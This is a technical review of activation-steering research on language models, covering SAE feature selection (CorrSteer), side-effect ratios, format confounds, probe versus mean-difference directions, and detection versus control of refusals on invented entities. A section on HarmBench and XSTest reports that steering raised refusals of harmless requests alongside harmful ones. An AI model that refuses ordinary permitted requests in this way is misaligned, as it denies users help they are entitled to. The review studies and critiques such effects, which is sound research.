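On MMLU, the maximum and mean are the same because the answer is one token. All-token pooling gives a different score, so it presumably includes the prompt. If so, the result supports selecting features from the output.

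Cho and colleagues attribute the failure of mean pooling to the dilution of features that fire on few tokens. Dilution might explain why a steering vector had little effect, but not why refusals fell from 44.64% to zero. The XSTest score of 53.65% is exactly what a model would get if it never refused, since 169 of the 315 prompts are harmless. Steering with mean pooling apparently eliminated every response that the classifier could recognise as a refusal, either by making the model comply or by garbling its output.

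### The side-effect ratio

An accuracy gain of 3 points could come from correcting 3% of answers, or from correcting 13% and spoiling 10%. To distinguish such cases, Cho and colleagues define the side-effect ratio (SER):

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{number of answers that changed from right to wrong}}{\text{number of answers that changed in either direction}}$$

On MMLU, A corrected 697 wrong answers on average and made 182 right answers wrong, so its ratio is 182/879, or 0.21. Fine-tuning on the same samples corrected 1,616 and made 1,108 wrong, for a ratio of 0.41. The net gains are 515 and 508 answers, so steering achieved about the same improvement with a third as many changes. This is good evidence that steering affected MMLU answers more selectively.

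The advantage was much smaller on Llama 3.1 8B. There, A corrected 299 MMLU answers and made 264 correct ones wrong, a ratio of 0.47 (264 out of 563), and accuracy rose only from 61.41% to 61.71%.

The ratio's formula counts only answers to the benchmark's own questions, so despite its name, it doesn't measure side effects outside the benchmark. Cho and colleagues' lay summary for ICML nevertheless describes it as counting unrelated answers that change. A model that refused every request would have a ratio of zero on HarmBench, because no refusal there counts as a mistake. A model that generally tended to answer "can't tell" would score well on ambiguous BBQ. P corrected 1,589 answers there and spoiled none, which fits such a tendency at least as well as it fits better reasoning about people.

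### Candidates that fail the intervention test

How many candidates survive P's test varies widely between tasks. On their project page, Cho and colleagues give these counts:

| Model and benchmark | Features kept by P |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 27 of 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 24 of 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ disambiguated | 17 of 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ ambiguous | 14 of 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 5 of 31 |
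| Gemma 2 2B, either version of BBQ | 7 of 25 |

On MMLU-Pro, all 31 candidate features correlated with correct answers at 0.21 or more, but 26 failed to improve accuracy on their own. Those 26 don't seem to have helped in combination either, since the other five together scored 35.08% and the full set scored 34.71%. If every candidate had changed answers at random, about 15 would have improved accuracy. Only five did, which suggests that many of the rejected features lowered accuracy or had no effect.

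The high survival rate on HarmBench is weak evidence that the features cause refusals. Llama 3.1 8B is a base model without safety training, and it refused only 0.71% of the test prompts. The validation split has about 12 prompts, so the unsteered model probably refused none of them, and a feature could pass by causing one refusal. Steering with the top-ranked feature alone produced a refusal rate of 0.36% on the test set, so it is surprising that 27 features each worked alone on validation. Selection was also unreliable, because at a rate of 0.71% the 108 training prompts would contain about one refusal, far too few to show what refusals have in common.

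The feature list for SimpleQA on the same model contains a more specific sign of chance candidates. If a feature fires on only one of $n$ responses, and that response is one of $k$ correct ones, its correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k(n-1)}}$$

If a feature fires on only one of 1,000 responses, and that response is one of the seven correct ones, the feature's correlation with correctness is 0.377. The top feature in nine of the 31 layers has exactly this correlation, most likely because each of these features fired on a single response that happened to be correct. Steering with the top feature from every layer left accuracy unchanged at 0.43%.

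### Subtracting features that go with failure

If features that correlate with success can help, removing those that correlate with failure might help too. Cho and colleagues tested this on Gemma by subtracting the decoder directions of negatively correlated features:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | One feature subtracted | One per layer subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.23 | 52.24 | 49.45 |
| MMLU-Pro, free output | 14.00 | 14.24 | 0.66 |
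| BBQ, disambiguated | 75.42 | 75.37 | 12.15 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.10 | 59.22 | 60.85 |
| HarmBench | 44.64 | 44.64 | 47.86 |

Subtracting one feature had almost no effect, but subtracting one per layer sharply lowered scores on two of the benchmarks. BBQ questions have three options, so an accuracy of 12.15% is far below the 33% expected from guessing. The model was probably failing to produce valid answers rather than reasoning worse.

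Cho and colleagues explain that negatively correlated features tend to be active on wrong answers and inactive on right ones, so subtracting them only adds noise. This explanation doesn't fit every feature they list. On ambiguous BBQ, a layer-19 feature for choices and decisions has a correlation of −0.464 but a coefficient of 9.74, which means it is quite active on correct answers. On disambiguated BBQ, the same feature has a positive correlation of 0.226. It apparently accompanies errors when the right response is not to choose, and correct answers when the question supports a choice. Its negative correlation therefore describes its relation to one dataset rather than a fault inside the model.

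The experiment also subtracts the same amount at every generated token, whether or not the feature is active there. Clamping the feature to zero would remove only the activity that is present. The results show that fixed subtraction is harmful, but some of these features may still contribute to errors.

### Better answers or better formatting

Gemma 2 2B often responds to MMLU questions with something other than A, B, C or D, which counts as wrong. Steering could therefore raise the score without improving the model's choice between the options. One way to test this is to restrict the output to the four letters. The published figures for MMLU are as follows:

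| Condition | Free output (%) | Forced A to D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52.23 | 55.39 |
| A, one seed | 56.32 | not reported |
| A, average of five seeds | 55.48 | not reported |
| A with semantic features only, average of five seeds | 55.12 | not reported |
| Shuffled labels | 6.24 | 28.63 |
| Random features | 6.29 | 28.66 |

Forcing a valid letter gains 3.16 points, compared with 4.09 for A on the same seed. Cho and colleagues take the 0.93-point difference as confirmation that steering does more than fix the format. But that seed was favourable to A. A's average over five seeds is only 0.09 points above the forced-letter score, which should hardly vary between seeds because the test set is fixed.

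Cho and colleagues' main counterargument is an experiment that removes all features with structural labels, such as punctuation and code syntax. These are the top features in 11 of the 25 layers. The features from the other 14 layers, with labels about medicine, research, mathematics and chemistry, still reached 55.12%, keeping 89% of the full gain. The researchers summarise this result as "Knowledge, not formatting" in their conference slides.

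The experiment sorts features by their labels rather than their effects, so a feature that is active in medical text may still make the model more likely to answer with a letter. The score of 55.12% is slightly below what the unsteered model achieves when it has to pick a letter, so better formatting could account for the entire score.

Another result from the appendix supports the same conclusion. When Cho and colleagues steered a single layer and also added the SAE's decoder bias, MMLU accuracy reached 55.38%. The bias is the same vector for every task and contains no information about which answers are correct. Cho and colleagues attribute its effect to closer adherence to the required format.

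MMLU-Pro allows a cleaner comparison because both the steered and unsteered models are restricted to valid options in the main results. With that restriction, A gained 0.53 points, compared with 3.56 with free output on one seed. The smaller gain is about four standard errors, so steering probably improves the choice of answer a little, but most of the improvement in free output seems to come from format.

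The same team's later work also supports a small effect. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) train a network to pick one SAE feature to amplify at each generated token. On MMLU, forcing the model to answer with a letter raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%, and the learned steering reached 55.55%. They credit the features with the last 0.36 points. The steering is still causal, since the vectors do change the output, but on MMLU they mostly change whether the model gives a valid answer.

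### What the controls rule out

Cho and colleagues ran the pipeline with randomly shuffled correctness labels, and separately with random features in place of the top-ranked ones. Both controls scored about 6% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Cho and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that the selected features capture the structure of the task. But a model that had only lost its knowledge would still score about 25%, so a score of 6% means that most outputs were not valid answers.

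Forcing the model to answer with a letter removes that problem, and the controls then score about 29%, compared with 55.39% for the unsteered model. So the control vectors damaged the model's ability to choose the right option as well as its formatting. This shows that correlation selects features one can add without badly damaging the model, but not that these features produce correct answers. A harmless vector that only encouraged single-letter replies would also beat both controls by a wide margin.

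The shuffled-label result is also hard to interpret. Only layer 1 had a correlation above the threshold, so the pipeline should have added at most one vector. Yet it did almost the same damage as adding random features in every layer. Either one weakly correlated feature was enough to cause this damage, or the procedure added features in layers where none had qualified.

Random features don't always cause a collapse. In the follow-up, Cho and colleagues amplified a random feature at each token in a single layer. Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ fell from 60.17% to 58.36%, and refusals on HarmBench rose from 41.46% to 45.35%. Amplifying whichever feature was already most active raised refusals to 48.03%, close to the 49.12% from the trained network. Most of the HarmBench gain could therefore be achieved without knowing which features go with refusal. A stronger control for CorrSteer would use random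 features that disturb the model as much as the selected ones do, as in Raj's experiments, and would force the model to answer with a letter in every condition.

### More refusals, including of harmless requests

A similar question arises on HarmBench, where every request is harmful and refusing is always correct. Cho and colleagues scaled all the coefficients up and down, and measured refusals of harmful HarmBench prompts, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, and MMLU accuracy:

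| Strength relative to normal | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4 | 2.37 | 52.21 |
| 0.25 | 51.43 | 5.33 | 52.30 |
| 0.5 | 54.64 | 9.47 | 52.31 |
| 1 | 60.36 | 21.89 | 52.00 |
| 1.5 | 60.36 | 36.69 | 51.37 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 6.51 | 49.89 |

At normal strength, steering raised refusals of harmful requests by 14 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 19.5 points, from 4 of 169 prompts to 37. These figures fit a general increase in refusals better than the targeted improvement in safety that Cho and colleagues describe. They also conclude that steering doesn't cause excessive over-refusal. XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately hard to distinguish from harmful ones, so the refusal rate on everyday requests is probably lower, but the paper doesn't measure it.

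They also call normal strength Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Every lower strength in the table, including zero, is also Pareto-optimal. The choice between them depends on how many additional refusals of harmless requests one would accept for each additional refusal of a harmful one. Going from half to full strength raises the refusal rate by 5.7 points on harmful requests and 12.4 points on harmless ones, which seems a poor trade-off for most uses.

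On the project page, Cho and colleagues say the steered model refused no harmless questions about historical events, definitions or figurative language, but the paper's appendix reports those zero refusal rates for the model without steering. When the steering strength is doubled, both refusal rates fall sharply. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming incoherent, so the low over-refusal there isn't an improvement either.

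### Why steering fails on mathematics problems

No variant improved the GSM8K score. S and P lost about a point each, while A fell from 54.44% to an average of 40.34%, with a standard deviation of 24.43 points over three seeds. Two runs at 54.44% and one at 12.13% would produce exactly this average and standard deviation. Other combinations are possible, but the result may reflect a large drop in one run rather than a loss of about 14 points in every run.

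Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed steering vector. Solving a problem in several steps requires different computations at different points, and a feature that helps at one step may interfere at another. Suppose a useful feature has an activation of 9 on one token of a 200-token solution and 0 on the others. If the coefficient is the maximum activation, steering adds 9 at every token. If it is the mean, steering adds only 0.045 at every token, which is negligible at the one token where the feature matters. They found that the larger coefficients degraded performance and used the mean for GSM8K, but no constant coefficient can reproduce the timing of the feature's activation.

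This explains a collapse under strong steering better than it explains the lack of any gain with S and P. The features may have been poor candidates. Their correlations with correct answers range from 0.17 to 0.35, too high to be chance with 1,000 samples, but their labels include crime-scene investigations, performance venues and semiconductor manufacturing. Such features could mark the kinds of problem the model tends to get right, in which case amplifying them wouldn't help it solve harder ones.

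Cho and colleagues suggest varying the coefficients from token to token, and their follow-up gives mixed support for this. Choosing a different feature at each token raised GSM8K accuracy slightly, from 54.62% to 55.65%, while fixed steering had produced no gain. However, the network that chose the features was also trained directly on correct answers. When they also varied the strength by token, using three rules, accuracy fell to between 40% and 42%. They attribute the drop to the network having learned to choose features at a fixed strength, so the test doesn't show whether variable strengths would work if the network had trained with them.

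## When the direction that detects a behaviour does not steer it

Most of CorrSteer's candidates for Llama 3.1 8B failed the intervention test on MMLU-Pro. Some of those features may have no causal role. But a direction that detects a behaviour can also steer it poorly for a geometric reason. A detector only has to separate two groups of activations, and it can do so partly by using activation components unrelated to the behaviour.

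### Filters and patterns

Suppose one microphone records a voice and a fan, while a second records only the fan. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the voice. The best detector of the voice therefore gives the two recordings weights of 1 and −1, even though the second contains no voice.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) analysed the same problem in brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in them. For the microphones, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue most needs to know where a function originates, and filter weights can mislead here because they can be large in places that contain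 only noise.

A probe's weight vector is a filter, used to detect the behaviour from the activation. Steering adds a vector to the activation, so the more natural choice seems to be the pattern, which is the change in activation that accompanies the behaviour in the data.

### The Fisher discriminant

For two groups of activations, the pattern is the mean difference, $\Delta\mu$. The corresponding filter is the Fisher discriminant, the direction $w$ along which the gap between the group averages is largest relative to the spread within the groups:

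$$J(w)=\frac{(w\cdot\Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma_W\,w}$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each number in the activation varies inside the groups and how pairs of numbers vary together. The length of $w$ doesn't affect $J$, so one can fix the gap $w\cdot\Delta\mu$ at 1 and look for the smallest spread. With a Lagrange multiplier $c$ for the fixed gap, setting the derivative to zero gives

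$$\Sigma_W\,w=c\,\Delta\mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad w\propto\Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

A two-dimensional example shows how far this can be from the mean difference. Let the mean difference be (1, 0), let both numbers have a variance of 1 within each group, and let their correlation be 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

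The second number has the same average in both groups, so it can't detect the behaviour by itself. But it shares most of the first number's noise. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first leaves the gap between the group averages at 1 and reduces the variance from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19.

AUROC, a common measure of detection, is the chance that a detector scores a random example with the behaviour higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For normally distributed groups with equal covariance, AUROC is $\Phi\big(\text{gap}/(\sqrt{2}\times\text{standard deviation})\big)$, which is 0.76 for the mean difference and 0.95 for the discriminant.

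The discriminant points 42 degrees away from the mean difference. Suppose the behaviour depends only on the first number. A push of length 1 raises that number by 1 along the mean difference, but by only 0.74 along the discriminant. The push along the discriminant also lowers the second number by 0.67, which does not affect the behaviour but moves the two numbers in opposite directions, when they normally rise and fall together.

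The probe would also be a misleading way to check whether the steering had worked. Adding (1, −0.9) raises the first number by 1, the normal gap between the groups, but it raises the probe's score by 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, nearly twice the normal gap.

Sadeghi and Becker show how to get the pattern back from the filter, following Haufe's method. One multiplies the filter by $\Sigma_h$, the covariance across all examples from both groups. If the groups are equally common, $\Sigma_h$ differs from $\Sigma_W$ here only in that the first number's variance is 1.25, and the product is

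$$\Sigma_h\,w=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.44\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the direction of the mean difference again.

None of this proves that the mean difference steers better, because the example assumed that the behaviour depends only on the first number. If later layers computed $x_1-0.9x_2$, the same score as the probe, a push of length 1 along the probe would change that score by 1.35, compared with 1 along the mean difference. Only an experiment can show whether the later layers use the first number alone or this score.

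### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

The term $\lambda I$ adds the same amount, $\lambda$, to the variance of every dimension. When $\lambda$ is large, it swamps the correlations and the direction approaches the mean difference. It is also a practical necessity, because a covariance matrix with thousands of dimensions has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, the family looks like this:

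| $\lambda$ | Direction | Angle from mean difference | AUROC | Rise in first number per unit push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42° | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.78 | 0.997 |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 | 1 |

Sadeghi and Becker, like Raj, compared directions at strengths that disturb the model equally. They measured this disturbance by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They steered along each direction at six strengths, then interpolated to find its effect at a fixed, small divergence.

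The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The steering effect for truthfulness was the change in the log-probability gap between a true TruthfulQA answer and the most likely false one. The effect for sentiment was the change in the log-odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible" after a restaurant or shop review that ended "Overall, the experience was".

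The table gives $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. Ranges cover directions that the data couldn't distinguish from the best one. The last two columns compare the direction at $\lambda=\tau$, which is at or near the best probe, with the mean difference:

| Concept and model | Best for detecting ($\lambda/\tau$) | Best for steering ($\lambda/\tau$) | Steering effect at $\lambda=\tau$ (mean difference = 1) | Same, with matched texts |
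|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In every row, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. In Gemma, the most extreme case, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, hardly better than guessing, yet steering along it changed the model's preference for true answers about as much as in Qwen.

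Sadeghi and Becker used the matched texts to address a possible confound. In the main sentiment experiment, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. When they used the steering prompts both to find the directions and to test them, the same ordering held in all six cases. The near-equality of probe and mean difference for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Qwen, and shrank to about half in Gemma. Truthfulness in Gemma changed in the opposite direction, mainly because the mean difference lost two-thirds of its effect when they removed an instruction from the prompt.

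They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better towards the mean-difference end in 59 of them. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The ranges for detecting and steering overlapped in four of the 59 and were cleanly separated in the other 55. Neighbouring layers of the same model are hardly independent, so this is better regarded as a consistent result in three models than as 59 confirmations.

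The two-dimensional example seems to explain most of the pattern. At $\lambda=\tau$, the directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. They could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard for the same side effect, which isn't enough to compensate. If only the part along the mean difference counts, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 and 1.4 times the strength should have 0.42 times the effect of the mean difference. These predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or more in all six cases, but they weren't exact. For sentiment in Qwen, an intermediate direction had 1.51 times the effect of the mean difference, above the predicted 1.19, so other parts of that direction must have contributed.

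The position of the best steering direction is much less certain. For sentiment, intermediate directions beat the mean difference by 27% to 56% on held-out data, but with matched texts this advantage vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, intermediate directions had a clear advantage only at some layers other than the main one. Rotating the activation towards the direction, instead of adding the direction to it, also produced an advantage for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen. However, this method applied the rotation selectively and let intermediate directions act more strongly on the task than on the neutral text used to equalise the side effect. There is no good reason to expect one value of $\lambda$ to work best everywhere.

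Sadeghi and Becker also tested the distinction between filters and patterns in a different way, by transferring directions between models. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A steering direction is a change in the activation, so the map $M_{A\to B}$ carries it from model A to model B. A probe turns an activation into a score, so using A's probe on B requires mapping B's activations back to A, and the probe's weights become $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$.

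Gemma's mean differences steered the other models much better when transferred by the steering rule than by the probe rule. With the steering rule, they had 62% to 81% of the effect of the other models' own mean differences. With the probe rule, they had between −13% and 7%. Across all pairs of models, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance, while transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. These two sets of percentages measure different things, and the maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so this is only weak evidence that models are more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed.

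The main experiments also have limits. Two directions that disturb Wikipedia sentences equally may not disturb answers equally, and a change in log-probabilities may not change what the model writes. All the directions came from one family, so the best steering direction overall could be outside it. Even so, a researcher with a good probe can compute the mean difference from the same activations with almost no extra computation, so it would be careless to test only the probe.

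### Invented entities: detection without refusal

Sadeghi and Becker compared two roles for one concept. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which a model's activations reveal that a question is about something that doesn't exist, but the model answers anyway. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and started with an easier behaviour for comparison.

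The easier behaviour was output format. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped it in the three backticks that mark a code block. JSON starts with an opening brace, so Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output vector of the backticks from that of the brace. Adding the resulting direction at layers 20 to 25 of 26 removed the backticks from every response, while 100 random directions and 10 directions from unrelated pairs of tokens had no effect. The same direction also detected the format, since projecting activations onto it separated responses with and without backticks.

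This success is unsurprising because, near the end of the model, adding one token's output vector and subtracting another's raises the first token's score relative to the second's almost by construction. Reading the same direction there amounts to checking which of the two tokens the model is about to write.

The test of the harder behaviour used 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. Some of this separation may reflect spelling rather than knowledge, because invented names can look unusual and the length of the name's input vector alone classified 83% of the entities correctly. But one attention head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

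Steering with the detectors had mixed results:

- The mean difference between invented and real entities made the model refuse less and fabricate more.
- An SAE feature that was active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones didn't change refusals, even at 50 times its normal activation.
- A direction built from the output vectors of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus those of confident ones, such as "The", reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%.

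The last of these is an exception to the paper's title because it both detected invented entities and had a substantial effect. But Galeone and colleagues chose the words for it by hand, based on how replies begin, so it is closer to the format direction than to a detector learned from activations.

They built the control direction from output vectors too. It promotes the words "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" over "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Its cosine was 0.12 with the hand-picked detector and −0.06 with the mean difference. These two detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction to compare it with. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx 0.02$, so 0.12 is above chance but far from 1, the value at which the detection and control directions would coincide.

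Galeone and colleagues found similar cosines, from 0.12 to 0.20, in four models, and nearly the same value before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). They regard this consistency as evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of words. There is a simpler explanation for the small positive value. Each detector list has five words and each control list has four. "I" is on the promoted side of both directions, "The" is on the opposed side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the words' output vectors had equal length and were at right angles, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

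$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4\times 0.5}}\approx 0.11$$

Using the same lists in every model would then produce similar values each time. The cosine of −0.06 for the mean difference doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the detector and the control direction are unrelated.

### What the 15-degree rotation shows

To combine detection with control, Galeone and colleagues rotated the hand-picked detector towards the control direction:

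$$d(\theta)=\cos\theta\;d_{\text{detect}}+\sin\theta\;d_{\perp}$$

Here $d_{\perp}$ is the part of the control direction at right angles to the detector, scaled to length one. Rotating the detector by 15 degrees keeps 97% of it and raises its cosine with the control direction from 0.12 to about 0.37. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% for plausible-sounding ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Among 55 questions about real things, steering caused one false refusal.

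Steering gives a large gain, but it is unclear how much the rotation contributes. In the preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 60% of the time without steering, 85% with the detector alone, 90% after the 15-degree rotation and 80% with $d_{\perp}$ alone. The three steered results differ by at most two responses. The published results for the new questions cover only the rotated direction and no steering, so the detector alone might have done just as well.

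The construction of the control direction also limits what its success means. Adding the output vectors of refusal words shortly before the output makes a refusal more likely, regardless of what the model has computed about the entity. The low rate of false refusals suggests some selectivity, but the direction need not carry information about which entities exist to produce it. Adding a vector of fixed size will change the response when refusing and answering are almost equally likely, but not when one is much more likely than the other.

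Sadeghi and Becker saw something similar when they steered models towards "I don't know" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They sorted wrong answers from uncertain to confident by how often the model repeated them when asked again. With side effects held equal, steering with the mean difference turned 44%, 30% and 18% more of the uncertain errors into abstentions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but only 5%, 4% and 2% more of the confident ones. A random direction also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, but much less strongly. Among errors for which the model sometimes produced the right answer, the mean difference corrected only 11%, 3% and 3%, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction.

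In that experiment, the probe steered nearly as well as the mean difference, with gains of 32, 28 and 18 points on uncertain errors. Different labels may explain why the probe worked here but failed on invented entities. Sadeghi and Becker labelled questions by whether any of the model's own six answers was correct, and the model already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions it never answered correctly. Their labels therefore largely recorded the behaviour they wanted to produce. Galeone and colleagues labelled questions by whether the entity was real, a fact about the prompt, then tried to change whether the model refused. Their result may reflect the difference between an entity being real and the model refusing as much as a gap between detecting a concept and controlling it.

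### Why the angle does not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues tested whether a small angle between the detector and the control direction means that a behaviour is easy to steer, and found that it does not. The format result had suggested an angle of zero, but only because the same vector was used as both detector and control direction. When they built a format detector from activations instead, it was nearly at right angles to the control direction, as with invented entities, even though format was completely steerable.

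The comparison between models led to the same conclusion. Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B had similar cosines, but Llama refused all the questions about invented entities, Qwen refused 40%, and Gemma fabricated answers to about 70%. Gemma 2 9B had a cosine of 0.13, almost the same as the 2B version, but the intervention that had worked on the smaller model did not work on it.

One suggestion is to ask instead whether the direction that controls a behaviour can also detect it. The format direction had an AUROC of about 1, while the refusal direction had an AUROC of only about 0.7 at separating invented from real entities. This is a hypothesis rather than a tested rule, because it rests on two behaviours. The test also requires a direction already known to control the behaviour, so it can't replace the intervention.

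### Steering towards an answer that researchers cannot read

In the reverse case, a direction steers well although the activations don't seem to contain the relevant information. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for both kinds of mismatch in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 12 short tasks such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital.

The steering directions were function vectors, which represent a task rather than a particular answer. Nadaf computed the average activation on prompts with 15 worked examples of a task and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Nadaf then added the difference while the model answered a new question without examples. To test whether the answer was readable, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer and so shows which tokens the model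 would rank highest if it stopped there. The lens succeeded on a task if the correct token was among the top ten for more than 10% of questions at the best layer. Steering succeeded if its accuracy was above 10%.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected the most common mismatch to be answers that one could read but not steer. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model fit this description, while in 10 one could steer the answer but not read it. Two of the first three involved reversing the sentiment of a phrase, where Nadaf replaced the usual lens score with classifying the answer as positive or negative. Guessing would exceed 10% on that measure, so only one of the three is a clear case.

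One of the largest gaps was on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering at layer 4 made the model name the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens found it for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer. But the lens was applied to the unsteered model, and at the last layer it reproduces that model's own next-token ranking. A low score there means the model wasn't about to give the answer, which is what steering is meant to change.

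Differences in scoring may also explain some of the ten mismatches. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next token. Even after steering, the lens detected the capital in at most 7.8% of cases on this model. If that figure includes the last layer, the capital must usually have appeared later in the steered model's response or begun with a different token from the one Nadaf looked for.

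The logit lens can also miss information that is present in another form. Nadaf trained small neural networks to predict the answer from the unsteered activations, and compared them with networks trained on shuffled answers. The networks recovered information in 5 of the 10 cases. When the task was to give a word's first letter, the lens found the answer for 8.1% of words in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the network for 91.2%, and the shuffled control for 34.6%. The other five cases remained unreadable, but each task had fewer than 100 distinct inputs, so a larger dataset or a different probe might succeed. A simpler correction, which rescales and shifts each layer's activations before applying the lens, recovered only 1 of the 14 cases counted in this part of the study.

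The function vectors were just as hard to interpret. For tasks where steering accuracy was above 90%, applying the model's final scoring step to the vector gave mostly unrelated word fragments. Nadaf concludes that the vectors represent instructions, such as "find the opposite", which later layers carry out. This fits the vectors' success at early layers. A researcher who judged such a vector by the words it seems to promote would wrongly discard it.

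### Candidates that stage one never proposes

The mean difference, a stage-one method, did find these function vectors, but it compared prompts with examples to prompts without them. A search that ranked directions by how well they revealed the correct answer could have missed them. The label therefore determines which candidates a search can find, as well as which confounds can affect its results. For truthfulness in Gemma, an AUROC cutoff above 0.596 would have excluded the mean difference, even though it steered the model.

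Some effective directions have no correlation with anything in the data. For example, one hidden value in Makelov and colleagues' toy network is always zero, so no ranking by correlation could select it, yet changing it changes the output. There may be many such directions. Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner's report of more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. A method that computes one mean difference per layer would produce at most one direction for each.

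Some of these probably wouldn't be useful for understanding the model, because they work through pathways it doesn't normally use. But they affect how to interpret a negative result. If every candidate fails in stage two, the experiment has shown that those candidates don't steer the behaviour under the conditions tested, but it provides very little evidence about whether some other direction would.

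Testing a random sample of the rejected features gives a rough estimate of how many steering features the ranking missed. If none of 60 randomly chosen features steers the behaviour, probably fewer than 5% of the rejected features do, because if 5% did, a sample of 60 would include none of them only $0.95^{60}\approx 4.6\%$ of the time. At 72 generations per feature, this test takes 4,320 generations. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, however, 5% is still 800 features, and the test does not cover directions outside the dictionary or features that work only in combination.

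## When a feature fires on a concept but does not produce it

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by looking at the texts that activate it through the encoder, but they steer with its decoder direction. Adding that direction may not make the model write about the labelled concept, and researchers disagree about how often it does.

### How features get their labels

A language model usually writes a feature's label after reading the passages in a large text collection where the feature fires most strongly. The public website Neuronpedia provides such labels for the Gemma Scope SAEs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) write in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers normally check a label by steering with the feature alone, at one typical strength.

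A label can accurately describe what activates a feature and still mislead someone who wants to steer with it. A feature that fires on the current token may mainly help the model predict what usually follows. Suppose a feature fires on "Dear" at the start of letters, and later layers use it to predict a name. Its label would be something like "the greeting Dear", but amplifying it would make the model write names. The same passages would activate the feature however later layers used it, so researchers can't infer its effect from those passages.

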